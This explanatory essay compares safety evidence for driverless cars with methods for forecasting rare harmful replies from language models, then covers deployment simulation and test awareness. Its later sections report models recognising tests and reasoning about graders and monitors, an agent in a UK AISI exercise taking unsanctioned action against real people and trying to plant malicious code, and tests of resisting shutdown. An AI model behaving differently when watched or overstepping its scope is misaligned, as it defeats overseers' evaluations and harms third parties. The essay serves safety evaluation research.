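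An assessor who uses this argument must also accept most of its conclusion at the start. To become 95% confident that the cars are as safe as human drivers, the assessor must start out 90% confident that they are a hundred times safer. Strigini, who helped develop the method, made much the same point in the 2025 exchange, writing that confidence after safe operation "depends heavily" on the confidence one can have beforehand. The method is still useful because the assessor has to state that starting confidence openly, where others can dispute it.

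A death during testing raises the required mileage more than it does in the classical calculation. In the simple formula, one death reduces the guaranteed confidence to zero, because a car with a fatality rate of zero can't have killed anyone. Zhao and colleagues avoid this by assuming that no car can do better than one death in 10¹⁵ miles, since a tyre or a steering part can always fail. With their 90% starting confidence and one death, their formula requires about 1.6 billion miles to show parity with human drivers, compared with 435 million by Kalra and Paddock's method. The strong initial belief shortens a test without deaths, but a death contradicts that belief, so more miles are needed to restore confidence.

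### Permission before the miles

Driverless taxis began carrying passengers long before any company had driven 275 million miles. The companies relied on restricted use, gradual expansion and written arguments.

Littlewood and Strigini's formula, applied to miles instead of hours, shows how a fleet of cars can expand in stages. After 10 million death-free miles, an observer who began with no opinion would give the fleet a 91% chance of driving another million miles without a death, and a 9% chance of driving another 100 million. The operator can therefore justify a small next step much sooner than a large one, and the death-free miles from each step support a slightly larger next step.

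Waymo, the driverless-taxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, generally expands in stages. It opened its Houston and Dallas services in February 2026 to people on an interest list and admitted the general public in August, after carrying more than 100,000 riders in Houston and nearly 150,000 in Dallas. In July, Waymo announced that its own employees would be the first to ride without a human specialist in the car in San Diego, Las Vegas, Tampa and Denver. In Dallas it planned to drive the freeways without passengers before offering freeway rides. When it introduced a new vehicle, the Hyundai Ioniq 5, it put a specialist on board.

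Each service is also limited to certain roads, speeds, weather and other conditions, which engineers call its *operational design domain*. This is an operating limit like the 3,300 kW limit at Shoreham, but it is harder to define because it involves many conditions, not just a load. The software can enforce a boundary on a map much more reliably than a control-room crew could keep an engine below its limit.

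The written argument that a car is safe is called a safety case. UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, sets out what a safety case should cover but does not prescribe a number of test miles. Salako and Muhammad describe the standard as a structure for scrutinising the evidence behind a company's safety claims. Waymo has its own safety case and formally reviews the safety of its cars before releasing them on public roads. Waymo itself decides whether they pass, which is a weaker check than LILCO faced when a licensing board made it defend its generators against hostile witnesses.

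US federal rules did not require a company to prove to the government before launch that its software drove safely. Carmakers certify their own vehicles against federal equipment standards, and the federal road-safety agency, NHTSA, can investigate and order recalls afterwards. Since 2021, the agency has also required operators of automated vehicles to report their crashes. States decide who may operate on their roads, and California has separate permits for testing with a driver, testing without one and carrying the public.

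Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires self-driving vehicles to be at least as safe as "careful and competent" human drivers. That is a higher standard than the average driver, so it is harder to demonstrate through miles driven. Regulation 157, from the United Nations body that writes vehicle rules for many countries, took effect in 2021. It first allowed automated lane-keeping only at up to 60 km/h, on roads closed to pedestrians and cyclists. The body later raised the speed limit to 130 km/h.

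### The record so far

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo publishes crash figures for those miles alongside an estimate of the crashes human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same places. The counts below are calculated from its published differences and percentages.

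| Crashes in 271.3 million miles | Waymo | Human benchmark | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone seriously injured or killed | 3 | 58 | 95% |
| Anyone injured | 183 | 1,024 | 82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% |

The gap in serious crashes is too large to be luck. Given three observed crashes, the true rate would produce at most about eight over the same distance, at 95% confidence, while the benchmark is 58. Waymo counts crashes regardless of fault.

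Waymo counts deaths in the same category as serious injuries, and Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* reports that the company does not yet have enough miles to analyse fatal crashes separately. At the 2013 national rate, about three people would have died over 271 million miles, so a record of zero to three deaths could not show whether the cars are safer or less safe than that rate.

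Waymo's fleet has almost certainly driven more than 275 million miles. At the end of June it was 3.7 million miles short, counting only the five cities, and Waymo had reported driving over 4 million miles a week, so it would have reached that distance in early July. But Kalra and Paddock's threshold assumes no deaths, and the published figures don't establish that there were none. If each of the three crashes in Waymo's most serious category had killed one person, the required distance would be 711 million miles. The national death rate also covers freeways, rural roads and motorcycles, while Waymo's comparison covers city streets. Passing 275 million miles is therefore mostly symbolic, and the injury figures are much better evidence that the cars are safe.

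Waymo's staff did that analysis, using crash reports that the company must file with NHTSA. Quartz (2026) reports that the research, some of it with the reinsurer Swiss Re, has been peer reviewed. Some of its choices favour the cars. Human drivers fail to report about 32% of injury crashes to the police, so Waymo raises the human benchmark. The correction is reasonable, but it is a national estimate and may not fit these cities. Without it, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%. Waymo makes no such correction for serious injuries or airbags, which probably makes human drivers look safer than they are. It also marks a crash as "unknown" in the serious category if it can't get the police report in time.

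The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American insurers fund, published its own comparison in July 2026, covering about 50 million Waymo miles in four cities between 2021 and 2024. The researchers judged that an ordinary driver would have told the police about only 22% of the 736 reported crashes. On that basis, Waymo had 1.28 crashes per million miles against 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026), and 81% fewer crashes with injuries.

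The results varied widely between cities. ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo driverless cars crash less often than human drivers, IIHS study finds* gives reductions of 76% in Phoenix, 71% in Los Angeles and 35% in San Francisco. In Austin, where the cars had driven few miles, their crash rate was 4% higher than that of human drivers. An average over several cities can hide places where the cars do worse, and a company can't know in advance whether a new city will be one of them.

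Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) collects several other objections. Some critics say it is unfair to compare new cars full of sensors with an average that includes old cars and distracted drivers, because the result may mostly show how well automatic emergency braking works. This matters for judging whether the software drives better than an attentive person in an equally modern car, but it matters less to pedestrians, who share the street with average drivers. Phil Koopman, a safety specialist at Carnegie Mellon University, argues that total figures can serve as public relations that plays down unusual cases, traffic jams and minor incidents. David Harkey, the president of the IIHS, warned that current data collection is not good enough to monitor a large expansion. Other operators do not have to publish their driverless mileage, so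 outsiders can't calculate their crash rates, and Waymo's record provides little evidence about their cars.

### New software and new cities

All these calculations assume that the car and its surroundings stay the same. But the company updates the software repeatedly, so the 271 million miles were driven by many versions of the car. An update might fix one fault and introduce another, or unintentionally change how the car behaves in some situation. A new city brings different junctions, weather and driving habits. The old miles are evidence about a new version or city only to the extent that it resembles the old ones.

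Zhao and colleagues calculated how many more death-free miles a car needs when it moves to a new city. Suppose it has driven 69 million death-free miles in city A, just enough for 95% confidence given the strong prior belief described above, and the company now wants to make the same claim in city B. If the assessor is certain that B is no more dangerous for the car than A, the car needs no more miles. If the assessor is 99% sure, it needs about 19 million death-free miles in B. At 80% sure, it needs about 170 million, more than it needed in A. The same figures apply when A and B are an old and a new version of the software.

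In the last result, evidence from A makes B harder to approve because the assessor began with strong engineering evidence about the car in A but, in this calculation, has only an 80% belief about how B compares. Evidence from A should not have this effect, and if the engineering evidence applies to B directly, the assessor should use it there as well. The example still shows that a small doubt about similarity can quickly cancel the benefit of a large mileage.

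Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, considered a milder change, in which the same car in the same city moved from winter into summer. They assumed that 14% of winter driving situations and 9% of summer ones were hazardous, and gave the assessor 90% confidence that summer was no worse, along with some direct prior confidence about summer. On these assumptions, 1,000 failure-free winter situations were worth about 120 summer ones. Further winter driving added less and less, because it could not remove the doubt about whether the two seasons were comparable.

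When a company fixes a fault after a crash, it is more cautious to keep the failure in the record and assume that the repair changed nothing than to start counting from zero with the repaired software, as the company may be tempted to do. The repair may not have worked. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) cites a 1997 result by Littlewood and Wright that supports this approach. By that standard, a driverless-car company could claim credit for its old miles only if it also counted the crashes that happened during them.

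## Forecasting rare failures of language models

A language model is a program that writes text in reply to a *query*, the text a user sends it. Before release, its developer tests it on an *evaluation set*, usually hundreds or thousands of queries. *Deployment*, the model's release and subsequent use, involves far more queries. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) puts ChatGPT's traffic at more than 2.5 billion messages a day, or about 29,000 a second. At that rate, users can send more queries in the first second than the developer tried in all its tests.

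By the rule of three, a test of 1,000 queries with no harmful reply can't rule out 7.5 million harmful replies a day at this volume, and even a test of three million can't rule out 2,500. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) notes that 2,000 test runs typically turn up no failures, so a developer can't tell from such a test whether retraining a model has made its rare failures rarer.

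Testers of driverless cars face the same shortage of trials. But a tester can learn more from a language model's harmless reply than from a mile without a crash, because the tester can measure how close the model came to giving a harmful one.

### The elicitation probability

A language model writes its reply one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it gives every possible next token a probability, and the software usually picks one at random according to those probabilities. The same query can therefore produce a refusal nine times and a harmful answer the tenth. A query's *elicitation probability* is the chance that it produces a particular bad behaviour.

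Suppose one query has an elicitation probability of one in 1,000 and another has one in a billion. A tester who collects one reply to each will almost certainly record two refusals. If users send each query a million times, the first will produce about 1,000 harmful replies and the second probably none.

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, showed how much harmful behavior a test can miss when it collects only one reply per request. They sent 313 harmful requests from a public benchmark to five small models, without trying to get around the models' safety training. For each request, they first collected the reply each model produced by choosing the most likely next token at every step, then 10,000 random replies. The table gives the share of requests that drew at least one harmful reply.

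| Model | One reply per request | 10,000 replies per request |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Another AI model judged which replies were harmful, and its mistakes may account for some of the increase. A judge that wrongly flags one harmless reply in 10,000 would flag at least one reply to about 63% of requests. Olmo's 17.9% suggests that this judge errs less often than that on ordinary refusals, but the larger figures probably include some false alarms.

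*Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (Broadwater, 2026) also found that models with similar scores on a conventional benchmark can fail at quite different rates when a tester repeats the same queries. The method, adapted from stress tests of electronics, raises the temperature, a setting that makes the choice of tokens more random, so that failures appear sooner. Broadwater counts gibberish as a failure along with harmful text, so the rates measure unreliability more than danger.

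Multiplying the probabilities that a model gives to each token in a sentence yields the chance that it would write exactly that sentence. This takes one pass through the model, which is much less compute than sampling thousands of replies, and it can measure chances as small as one in a trillion, which are too small to estimate by sampling in practice. However, a harmful reply can take many forms, and the calculation covers only one of them.

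### From a thousand queries to ten million

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) used elicitation probabilities to forecast failures that the evaluation set is too small to contain. Most of the researchers worked at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models.

Much of the risk in deployment comes from the few queries with the highest elicitation probabilities, so the method estimates how high these will be among n queries. It first converts each query's elicitation probability p into a score:

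s = −ln(−ln p)

The score rises with p. Because the score has no upper or lower limit, it is easier to extrapolate than p, which must stay between 0 and 1.

The next step uses extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in big samples. Under fairly general conditions, the largest of many independent values follows one of three types of distribution. If it is the type called Gumbel, then among the high scores the fraction of queries above s shrinks by a constant factor for every fixed step up in s. Writing S(s) for that fraction, its logarithm is nearly a straight line:

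ln S(s) ≈ a × s + b

The slope a is negative, because fewer queries reach higher scores. The riskiest of n queries should score about as high as the level that one query in n exceeds. Setting S(s) to 1/n gives −ln n = a × s + b, and therefore

s = −(ln n + b) / a

Undoing the conversion turns this score back into a probability, p = e^(−e^(−s)). (The published paper has a minus sign in front of b, which is a slip.)

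Jones and colleagues estimate a and b by fitting a line to the ten highest scores in the evaluation set. The theory does not guarantee that a model's scores are of the Gumbel type. Jones and colleagues expect them to be by analogy with training, in which a model's error falls predictably as computing effort grows. Trying more queries and keeping the riskiest is also a kind of search, so its result might improve in a similar way. Because this is an intuition, the case for the straight line depends on experiments.

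The line implies that each tenfold increase in the number of queries multiplies −ln p by the same factor, where p is the elicitation probability of the riskiest query. Suppose tests show that one query in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 0.0001, and one in 1,000 has at least 0.001. The values of −ln p are 9.21 and 6.91, so the factor is 0.75. Forecasts for larger numbers of queries multiply −ln p by 0.75 again for each further tenfold increase.

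| Number of queries | −ln p for the riskiest query | Its elicitation probability |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9.21 | 0.01% |
| 1,000 | 6.91 | 0.1% |
| 10,000 | 5.18 | 0.56% |
| 100,000 | 3.89 | 2.1% |
| 1 million | 2.91 | 5.4% |
| 10 million | 2.19 | 11% |

The formula gives the same results with a ≈ −8.0 and b ≈ −22.4. In the tested range, increasing the number of queries tenfold raised the probability tenfold. Continuing that pattern would give 10% at 100,000 queries, 100% at a million and an impossible 1,000% at ten million.

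The forecast is sensitive to small errors in the tests. If the one-in-1,000 query had a probability of 0.002 instead of 0.001, the forecast for ten million queries would be 28%; at 0.0005, it would be 3%. With an evaluation set of 1,000 queries, the ten highest scores run only from about the one-in-100 query to the one-in-1,000 query. The method therefore extends a line across several factors of ten in rarity from data that cover only one.

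### How accurate the forecasts were

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. For each substance, a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet trained only to be helpful wrote 100,000 queries, and the researchers discarded any that already contained the answer. They then calculated separately how likely Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base versions of both were to reply with one particular sentence giving correct information.

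Forecasts of the riskiest of 90,000 queries, made from 900 test queries, were within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. Across all the sizes tried, from 100 to 1,000 test queries and from 10,000 to 90,000 in the simulated deployment, 72% of forecasts were that close. The average miss was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50. Since most forecasts missed by less than one order of magnitude, the others must have missed by more than three on average. Many of these larger misses would not change a decision, because the probability of one exact sentence is usually tiny, and it hardly matters whether it is one in a billion or one in a trillion.

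For comparison, the researchers fitted a bell curve to all the scores, a method they call the log-normal baseline. It underestimated the highest probability 72% of the time, against 34% for the tail method. Underestimates are the dangerous kind of error because a developer may rely on them when deciding to release a model. The bell curve does badly because its shape depends mostly on ordinary queries, which are a poor guide to extreme ones.

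The researchers also forecast the fraction of queries whose elicitation probability exceeds a threshold, and the chance of at least one harmful reply if each query gets one reply. That chance can be high even when each query is very unlikely to produce a harmful reply. It is about 63% for 100,000 queries that each have a one in 100,000 chance. The table gives the average forecast errors in orders of magnitude, so an error of 1 means the forecast was off by a factor of ten.

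| What they forecast | Tail method | Log-normal baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Highest elicitation probability | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Fraction of queries above a threshold | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Chance of at least one harmful reply | 1.3 | 2.5 |

A smaller experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku came closer to measuring real harm. The researchers sampled at least 100 replies to each query and checked whether the key piece of information appeared anywhere in a reply. Using 100 to 1,000 test queries, they forecast how often the worst of up to 10,000 deployment queries would produce it. The forecasts were off by a factor of about 1.5 on average, compared with about three when assuming that deployment would be no worse than the tests. In cases where no test query produced the information in at least half of its replies but a deployment query did, the method predicted this three times out of four.

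Jones and colleagues also tested the method in cases without an attacker. They wrote roughly 100,000 system prompts, the standing instructions that tell a model what job to do, and asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet multiple-choice questions in which one answer was bad, such as resisting being shut down. The method's forecasts of the highest probability of the bad answer were off by 0.05 on average, compared with 0.12 for the baseline. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that a model's choice between two options may not reflect what it would do in an open-ended situation.

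The largest limitation is scale, since the simulated deployments were at most three orders of magnitude larger than the evaluation sets and small enough for a developer to have tested every query. Jones and colleagues argue that reaching billions of queries takes only slightly more extrapolation because the graph's axes are logarithmic. But a thousand test queries and one day of ChatGPT's traffic are more than six orders of magnitude apart, more than twice the largest gap they checked. The simulated deployments also contained the same kinds of queries as the tests, because one model following one set of instructions wrote all the queries for each substance.

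A company could also use the method during deployment by tracking the highest elicitation probability among real queries, refitting the line as queries arrive, and estimating how much longer it can keep the model deployed at low risk. Each estimate would then require a shorter extrapolation, similar to how driverless-taxi companies expand in stages.

### When the tests lack a rare kind of query

In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) investigated why such forecasts go wrong. They split the error into noise, the shape of the model's tail, and missing kinds of query.

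The noise comes from the random choice of evaluation queries. Its distribution is the same for every model apart from scale, and it tends to make forecasts too high. The fitting procedure assumes that about one query in 1,000 would exceed the highest of 1,000 scores. But an evaluation set sometimes contains an unusually risky query, and the chance of exceeding the top score, averaged on a log scale, is nearer one in 1,800. The fitted line therefore climbs too steeply, which probably explains why the forecasts in the 2025 experiments were too high about twice as often as too low.

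The scores may not follow a straight line beyond the tested range. If they curve upwards, the forecast is too low, and if they level off, it is too high.

The most dangerous source of error is a kind of query that the evaluation set lacks. Suppose one prompt in a hundred million makes a model likely to comply with a request it should refuse. An evaluation set of a million has about a 1% chance of containing such a prompt, while a deployment of ten billion will contain about 100. If the evaluation set contains none, the line describes only the common queries, and it can fit them perfectly while missing the failure. Likewise, the thin ruler's compression gave no sign that it would buckle.

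Schwarzer and Niekum tested the forecast on 85,601 real messages to ChatGPT that a public dataset marks as toxic. For eleven openly available models, six from the Qwen3 family and five from Gemma 3, they measured the probability that a reply would begin with an offensive word. They drew 44 test prompts at random, forecast the worst case for deployments of various sizes, and repeated this 200 times for each size. For all eleven models, the typical forecast was too low at some sizes. At the size where each model's forecast was furthest below the true probability, the true probability was between 5 and 246 times the forecast. The forecasts were not consistently better or worse for larger models.

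These results are less damaging to the method than they first appear. An evaluation set of 44 is tiny, and the 2025 forecasts had also been less accurate with fewer test queries. The 246-fold miss is the worst result for the worst model. But in a separate analysis of one of the Qwen models, Schwarzer and Niekum found that forecasts of a very similar score were too low with 1,000 test prompts and too high with 5,000 or 25,000. They think the scores level off near the top, so a line fitted to lower scores overshoots. More testing did not steadily improve the forecast, and a developer who doesn't know whether a forecast will be too high or too low can't correct for the error.

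Statistical checks may not reveal the problem either. *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile* (2026) examines a related technique, which estimates how quickly scores become rarer as they get more extreme. It reports that a striking pattern in a small sample can be pure noise and still pass a standard test of fit. In another case, a toxicity score that could not exceed 1 made extreme scores look far more common than they were.

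### Training a model to be predictable

If a model's scores on common queries tell us little about its scores on rare ones, no method can forecast rare failures well from the common queries alone. Schwarzer and Niekum therefore propose changing the model instead of the forecasting method. Engineers do something similar when they choose a steel that bends visibly before it breaks.

The training repeatedly splits a large set of queries at random into a small mock evaluation set and a large mock deployment set. It fits the line to the small set, measures how far the worst scores in the large set are from that line, and adjusts the model to reduce the gap. Without restrictions, the training can reduce the gap by making the model more dangerous. In one run, the forecast became much more accurate while the highest probability of a failure rose from about 0.11 to over 0.5. The main version therefore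 uses only adjustments that would lower a query's risk.

The first experiment used a small Qwen model instructed never to reveal a password. By design, 0.32% of the prompts were much stronger attacks than the rest, so a test set of 44 prompts had about an 87% chance of containing none of them. On passwords not used in training, the method cut the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60, or the error itself by a factor of roughly eight. Simply training the model to leak less, or correcting the forecast afterwards, cut the squared error by a factor of less than six.

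The comparison is less impressive than it looks because training the model to leak less and training it to be predictable each reduced the highest leak probability by about 40 orders of magnitude. After a reduction that large, a developer has little reason to care whether the forecast is accurate. In a second experiment, where a simulated agent crossed a grid with rare traps, training for predictability cut the squared error by a factor of 14, while ordinary training to do the task better cut it by a factor of 15.

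A gentler version of the training, which tries to change the model as little as possible, is the better test of the idea. On toxic messages from real users, it cut the squared error by a factor of 3.2 and improved the forecast for 33 of 40 held-out groups of messages. In one group, chosen because the original error was large, the forecast went from 1.8 orders of magnitude too low to within 0.3. The gain is modest, but the trained models still answered 79 of 80 ordinary questions normally. After an earlier attempt on the same kind of messages, most of the replies that the researchers sampled consisted of asterisks.

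Training for predictability needs a deployment-sized collection of training queries, so it can't prepare the model for a rare kind of query that the collection lacks. The researchers tested it only on new examples of the kinds they had trained on, and only on models of at most 8 billion parameters, which are small by current standards. Some individual prompts became riskier after training, although the worst cases generally improved.

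Another objection is that training may lower the model's score without making it safer. The password score measured only whether the first word of the reply was the password, so the training might have taught the model to reveal it later in the reply. Schwarzer and Niekum checked 8,064 longer replies from a larger Qwen model. Before training, it leaked the password in 388 of them, and afterwards in none. This is reassuring for the password game, where a leak is easy to recognise. Harmful advice is harder to recognise, so a developer would need an independent measurement that was not used in training.

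### Drawing out rare replies on purpose

The forecasts depend on good estimates of each query's elicitation probability, and ordinary sampling provides them only for fairly common failures. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) describes ordinary sampling as computationally infeasible for probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. Testers can instead use *importance sampling*, in which they make an altered model that produces the rare reply often, then correct the estimate for the alteration.

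The tester weights each reply drawn from the altered model by the probability that the original model would write it, divided by the probability that the altered model would. The estimated probability of harm is the total weight of the harmful replies divided by the number of all replies.

Suppose the original model answers a query harmfully once in 10,000 times. A tester who samples 500 replies has only about a 5% chance of seeing even one harmful reply. Now suppose that an altered model answers harmfully 20% of the time, and that each of those replies is 2,000 times less likely from the original. Among 500 replies about 100 will be harmful, and each counts as 1/2,000. The estimate is

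100 × (1 ÷ 2,000) ÷ 500 = 0.0001

which is the right answer. In practice the weights differ from reply to reply, and if a few are enormous, the estimate becomes unreliable. The altered model must therefore be unsafe, but otherwise as similar to the original as possible.

Angell and colleagues made such models by weakening the internal signal associated with refusing a request. To keep the altered models close to the originals, they either blended the two models' token probabilities or had the altered model write only the opening of a reply and the original finish it. Their estimates from 1,000 replies per request generally agreed with those from 10,000 ordinary replies. The method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary sampling, and it could estimate probabilities of about one in 10,000 from 500 samples. It also worked for estimating how often models flatter users or invent facts.

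The check is weakest for the rarest failures, where the method would be most useful. If a harmful reply has a probability of one in 10,000, there is a 37% chance that 10,000 ordinary replies will contain none. The comparison left out requests for which ordinary sampling had found no harmful replies, so it can't show how accurate the estimates are for those requests. The method also requires access to the model's internals, which the developer has but an outside assessor may not. It relies on an AI judge to recognise harm, and the experiments covered only single exchanges with models that do not reason at length before answering.

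Schwarzer and Niekum object that deliberately producing many severe failures may be dangerous, even during testing. The danger seems small when the failure is a paragraph of text on a researcher's computer. It would be much larger for a model that can send messages or run programs, unless the tester isolates the model completely.

Liu and colleagues use only the original model, so they don't need to build an unsafe one. They generate many replies at once and pause partway through. They then copy the partial replies that seem to be heading towards harm and drop some of the others. Suppose ten of 1,000 partial replies look suspicious. Those ten represent 1% of the total probability. If the tester replaces them with 500 copies, the copies share that 1%, so each counts as 1/50,000. The estimate is correct on average however the tester picks the suspicious replies, and a bad choice only wastes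 effort. Testers can also reuse the replies if they later change their definition of harm.

### Queries unlike the tests

An accurate probability for one query may not apply to another that means the same thing. Angell and colleagues had another AI model reword 309 of the harmful requests in 25 ways each, without trying to defeat the safety training. The rewordings often changed the estimated probability of a harmful reply by several orders of magnitude. For one request to Llama-3.1-8B, the estimate was about one in eight million, and the riskiest rewording raised it to 28%. The higher figure is the one that matters to a developer, and unlike the original estimate, it is large enough to check by ordinary sampling.

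A developer therefore needs estimates for many wordings and a way to extrapolate from them to untried wordings. Angell and colleagues split the 7,725 reworded requests at random, using 30% as an evaluation set to forecast the worst cases among the rest, which stood in for deployment. The forecasts matched well, but the test was easy because the deployment set was little more than twice the size of the evaluation set, and the random split put different rewordings of the same requests in both.

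Real users' queries may differ from the test queries in ways that no random split of a dataset reproduces. Jones and colleagues suggest building evaluation sets from past use or a small trial release, but they note that attackers adapt to the model and that people find new uses for it. Schwarzer and Niekum proved that two collections of queries can be almost identical by common statistical measures and still have very different worst cases. For example, if two queries in every billion are a new and effective kind of attack, the overall mix of queries hardly changes, but a deployment of a billion queries will contain about two such attacks.

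They also show how to build in a margin. If a developer is confident that queries above any given high score will be at most 100 times as common in deployment as in the tests, it can forecast for 100 times as many queries as it expects. In the worked example, a developer expecting 100,000 queries would use the forecast for ten million, which is 11% instead of 2%. The factor of 100 serves the same purpose as the factor of 1.5 on an aircraft's limit load, but aviation has decades of experience with its factor, and developers have little evidence for choosing one that will cover what attackers try next.

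## Replaying real conversations before a model's release

Forecasts from the riskiest test queries fail when real users send something the tests lacked. A company whose older model is already in use can test the next one on better material, the messages people have actually sent. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, published a method for doing this, called *deployment simulation*, in the summer of 2026. The unreleased model writes the next reply in each of a large sample of past conversations, and OpenAI counts the bad replies to forecast how common they will be after release.

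Real conversations also help because a language model can often detect a test from the wording of a task, and it may behave differently as a result. Engineers don't have this problem with parts such as crankshafts, which carry a load in the same way whether or not anyone is testing them.

### Recognising a test

*Evaluation awareness* is a model's recognition that it is being tested. If a model behaves well only when it recognizes a test, its results will be too optimistic, and more tests of the same type won't correct them. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) warns that models now distinguish tests from real use more often, so dangerous abilities could go undetected before release.

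Testers often study how a model behaves by placing it in an invented situation. For example, the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) wrote 297 scenarios in which a model works as a research agent inside an AI company. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, OpenAI's paper on the replay method, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) measured how easily GPT-5.2 could spot conventional tests. They gave transcripts to a separate copy of the model and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. It labelled at least 98.9% of the transcripts from every group of tests as tests, compared with 5.4% of real ChatGPT conversations.

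Much of this is harmless. The copy relied mostly on obvious cues such as exam-style questions, and knowing that a maths problem comes from an exam doesn't help anyone solve it. Some of the real conversations also looked like tests because users were trying out the model or asking for help with school assignments.

The more worrying figures come from tests of deception and cheating. Another AI model read GPT-5.2's *chain of thought*, the reasoning a model writes before it answers. GPT-5.2 wrote that its behaviour was being tested in 1.2% to 26.8% of these tests, depending on the group, compared with 0.018% of real conversations. It reasoned about how someone would grade or monitor it, which OpenAI calls *metagaming*, in 62% to 76% of the tests and 0.12% of real conversations.

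Newer models more often notice that they are being tested. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document for a September release, includes results from the testing organisation Apollo Research. Astra expressed awareness of a test in 41.1% of Apollo's samples at a high reasoning setting, against 27.7% for GPT-5.5, and in 50.6% at the highest setting. Apollo concluded that Astra's low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about the model in either direction.

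It is much harder to establish whether awareness changes behaviour. A tester can read a model's remark that it is in a test, but can't easily find out what the model would have done without that awareness. Williams and colleagues used an AI model to judge this from the chain of thought, and the judgements found an influence more often in conventional tests than in replayed conversations. OpenAI acknowledges that such judgements depend on interpreting the reasoning and don't establish a cause.

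In July 2026 the British institute ran one hacking exercise 122 times, with internet access on and the AI developers' cyber safeguards off. According to UK AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations in ten runs. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took most of these actions, and in the worst case tried to get malicious code into a real software project. The institute found no resulting harm and could not say how far the model believed it was in a fictional scenario. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* quotes reasoning in which the model judged the website to be real, though it apparently still thought the developers there were part of the exercise.

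The institute named several causes. In some runs, an error in the task description led the agent to believe, wrongly, that it could solve the exercise only by going beyond its intended scope. But the agent acted the same way in some runs where it had the instructions it needed, so the error can't be the whole explanation. The testers had also not told it to avoid deceiving people, which had seemed unnecessary for models trained to behave well. The institute's analysis of what the agent believed was unfinished, with mixed results, so the incident doesn't show whether a model that was sure it was dealing with real people would have held back.

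### How deployment simulation works

The method has five steps.

1. OpenAI picks messages at random from recent conversations with the current model, after automatically removing details that identify the user. It keeps each conversation up to and including the chosen message and deletes everything after it.
2. The new model writes the next reply, in conditions as close as possible to those of the real service.
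3. An automated audit searches the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has seen before.
4. OpenAI adds any important new kinds to its list, fixes the instructions by which an AI grader recognises each one, and counts. The share of replies that show a behaviour is the forecast of its rate after release.
5. After release, the same grader with the same instructions labels real conversations with the new model, and OpenAI compares the results with the forecasts.

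Suppose a user asked the old model to add up some hotel bills, then asked for the total in euros, then thanked it. If the second message is randomly chosen, the new model receives the bills, the old model's sum and the request for euros, and writes its own answer. The replay leaves out the user's thanks.

Because the messages are a random sample, easy and hard requests appear in the same proportions as in real use. If 40 of 200,000 new replies contain harassment, the forecast is 20 per 100,000. Conventional tests can't give such a figure because their writers choose difficult prompts. Deployment simulation doesn't require extrapolating to higher loads, but it assumes that the next model's users will behave like the last one's and that the replay works like the real service.

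Replayed conversations also seem hard to recognize as tests, at least in ordinary chat. According to OpenAI's June 2026 announcement of the method, *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment*, GPT-5.2 judged 5.1% of replayed conversations to be tests, compared with 5.4% of real ones.

### The forecasts for GPT-5.4

Williams and colleagues analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026. About 700,000 were with GPT-5.4, and about 200,000 each were with GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. The researchers tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour, of which eleven concerned harmful content, such as hate or help with violent crime, and nine concerned conduct, such as lying about search results.

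The team publicly registered forecasts for GPT-5.4 on 6 March 2026. After the release, they improved the simulation and registered new forecasts on 20 April. Nobody on the team looked at the outcomes until the next day, so the main forecasts were blind to the results, although the team finished them after the release. The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective.

The researchers first tested whether deployment simulation could predict if a behaviour would become more or less common. They compared it with OpenAI's existing *Challenging Prompts* tests, which reuse real conversations that had made earlier models misbehave. Among harmful-content behaviours whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, deployment simulation predicted the direction correctly 92% of the time, while the older tests did so 54% of the time.

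The percentages mean that simulation was correct in 12 of 13 cases and the older tests in 7. Three of the older tests' six errors concerned extremist content. Neither of the models under comparison had failed any of those prompts, so the tests predicted no change, which the researchers counted as wrong. Without those three cases, simulation was correct in nine of ten and the older tests in seven. It is fair to penalize the older tests for missing changes in extremist content, but a gap of two cases in ten is weak evidence that simulation is better on the rest.

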